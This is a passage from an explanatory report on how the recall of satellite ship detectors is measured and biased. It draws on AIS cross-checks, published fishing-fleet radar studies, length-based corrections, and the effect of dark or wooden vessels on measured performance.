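if it withholds the box: 1,000 × *p* × *k*

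The contract appears to treat a miss as ten times worse than a false alarm. If the buyer discovers every miss, the company should deliver any box with more than a 9% chance of being a ship. But if the buyer discovers only 2% of misses, the company loses less money by delivering only boxes with at least an 83% chance, so it has a financial incentive to hide doubtful ships.

BlackSky has offered a subscription for guaranteed imagery with service-level agreements, which are promises about service quality. If such an agreement covers only the supply of images, the company could fulfil it even if its detector missed half the ships in them. A useful promise about recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, would have to specify the types and sizes of the objects, the weather, and who labels the test images.

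### Ships checked against their radio signals

Firms can partly check a ship detector's results against broadcasts from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio device that many vessels carry to help prevent collisions. AIS broadcasts a ship's identity and position. If a ship broadcasts from inside the area of a satellite image when the image is taken, the detector should find that ship.

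Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used these signals to measure misses. They worked with Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit organisation that tracks fishing, and analysed radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. A simple program first searched for pixels much brighter than the sea around them:

brightness > average of the surroundings + *n* × their standard deviation

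The value of *n* ranged from 14 to 24, depending on the satellite and the period. A neural network then examined a small picture of each candidate, rejected false ones and estimated the object's length. It was right 97.5% of the time on test images. This figure does not measure recall, because the network judged only objects that the first program had already marked. It could not recover a ship that the first program had missed, and an analyst who checks only marked boxes has the same limitation.

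Paolo and colleagues measured recall by taking ships that had broadcast a position within two minutes of an image and counting how many the radar search had found.

| Length of ship | Share found |
|---|---|
| Over 50 metres | More than 95% |
| 25 to 50 metres | About 80% |
| 15 to 20 metres | About 60% |
| Under 15 metres | Most missed |

The threshold was deliberately adjusted to produce the figure for ships of 15 to 20 metres. Elsewhere, the paper gives more cautious figures of over 90% for ships of 50 metres and above, and over 70% for ships of 25 metres.

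A single recall figure would depend heavily on the mix of ships, so a company could truthfully advertise very different figures for the same detector. If 900 ships are over 50 metres and 100 are between 15 and 20 metres, the search finds about 915, or 92%. If the numbers are reversed, it finds about 635, or 64%.

Ships less than a kilometre apart are also harder to find, because a bright ship nearby raises the detection threshold. Suppose the sea has an average brightness of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. With *n* at 20, the threshold is 50, so a ship with a brightness of 90 becomes a candidate. If a second ship nearby raises the average to 12 and the standard deviation to 6, the threshold rises to 132 and the first ship is missed. This weakness matters when analysts are looking for ships that meet at sea. Planet's detector uses optical images instead, so it may not have the same problem.

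Some ships were missing from the map for other reasons. Paolo and colleagues excluded everything within a kilometre of shore, where rocks and uncertain coastlines cause false alarms. They also removed objects that stayed in the same place from image to image, which eliminated oil platforms but also ships anchored for a long time.

The researchers had no record of places without ships, so they could only estimate an upper limit on false alarms. They examined waters far from shore where few ships broadcast their positions, and counted every detection there as false. This gave at most 5.4 false alarms per 10,000 square kilometres, or about 2% of all detections. Maven's reported rate in Ukraine, ten per square kilometre, is nearly 20,000 times as high. Most of the difference probably comes from the background, since a steel ship stands out against the sea far more clearly than a truck does in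 a village.

### Ships that don't broadcast

Comparing detections with AIS signals can reveal missed ships only if those ships were broadcasting. Paolo and colleagues found that 72 to 76% of the industrial fishing vessels they mapped were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30% of other vessels. The test therefore measured recall on roughly a quarter of the fishing fleet. Some of the untracked fishing vessels may have been broadcasting where satellites receive signals poorly, but many had no device or had switched it off.

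Small boats are less likely to carry AIS and harder for radar to detect. Analysts can correct for this by calculating recall separately for each vessel length. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) did this for tuna-fishing vessels in the Indian and Pacific Oceans. In 24 radar images, the search found over 90% of 60-metre ships broadcasting AIS but about 20% of 20-metre ones.

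In its simplest form, the correction counts each detected ship as 1 / recall. Suppose that radar finds 30 ships that don't broadcast, ten each at 60, 40 and 20 metres, and that recall at these lengths is 90%, 55% and 20%. The estimated total is

10 / 0.90 + 10 / 0.55 + 10 / 0.20 = 79

The ten smallest detections account for 50 of the 79 ships, so a small error in their recall would change the total considerably. Kroodsma and colleagues also had to allow for errors in ship lengths estimated from radar. In the Indian Ocean, they had 88 detections without a matching signal and estimated that there were 172 such ships, plus or minus 30, which implies that radar missed about half of them.

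Kroodsma and colleagues' recall for small ships is much lower than the 60% that Paolo and colleagues found for ships of 15 to 20 metres. They used a different satellite and detection software, and studied the open ocean. A customer therefore can't apply one system's recall figure for 20-metre ships to another system.

Correcting for length doesn't account for other differences between ships, such as hull material. Wood and fibreglass reflect radar less strongly than metal, so a wooden boat may be harder to find than a steel one of the same length. *xView3-SAR* (2022), a public benchmark for finding dark fishing vessels, reports that the winning models had more trouble with small ships in the Adriatic than elsewhere, perhaps because fewer of the small ships there are made of metal. If the wooden boats in a region rarely broadcast and the steel ones usually do, recall measured on the broadcasting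 ships will be too high for the rest. The benchmark's analysis by size also counts only ships whose labels have medium or high confidence, which probably leaves out some of the ships that are hardest to detect.

A crew that wants to hide can also stay close to shore, travel among other ships, or meet another vessel in rough weather, when waves make small ships harder to distinguish. Some crews broadcast a false position instead. A detector that correctly finds nothing there may appear to have missed a ship, so deception can also make measured recall too low.

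These problems are much smaller for a large tanker that switches off its transmitter. Its steel hull still reflects radar, so a recall of more than 95% for ships over 50 metres may well apply to it, at least when it is alone. Kroodsma and colleagues also found that silent ships were larger than they had expected, with two thirds of those in their Pacific area over 40 metres long.

Developers can introduce a further bias if they use AIS to label training images. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026) takes its examples of empty sea from places with no ship confirmed by AIS, and acknowledges that these examples inevitably include ships that weren't broadcasting. These wrong labels do the same harm in training and testing as the missing labels described earlier, but they specifically affect dark ships. People who search the images by eye can correct some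 of the labels.

Aircraft have a similar radio system, ADS-B, which Safran.AI already uses as a data source, although military aircraft can switch it off. Tanks and missile launchers don't broadcast their positions publicly, so a company that sells detections of them needs planted targets, sharper images or a separate search to find out how many it misses.
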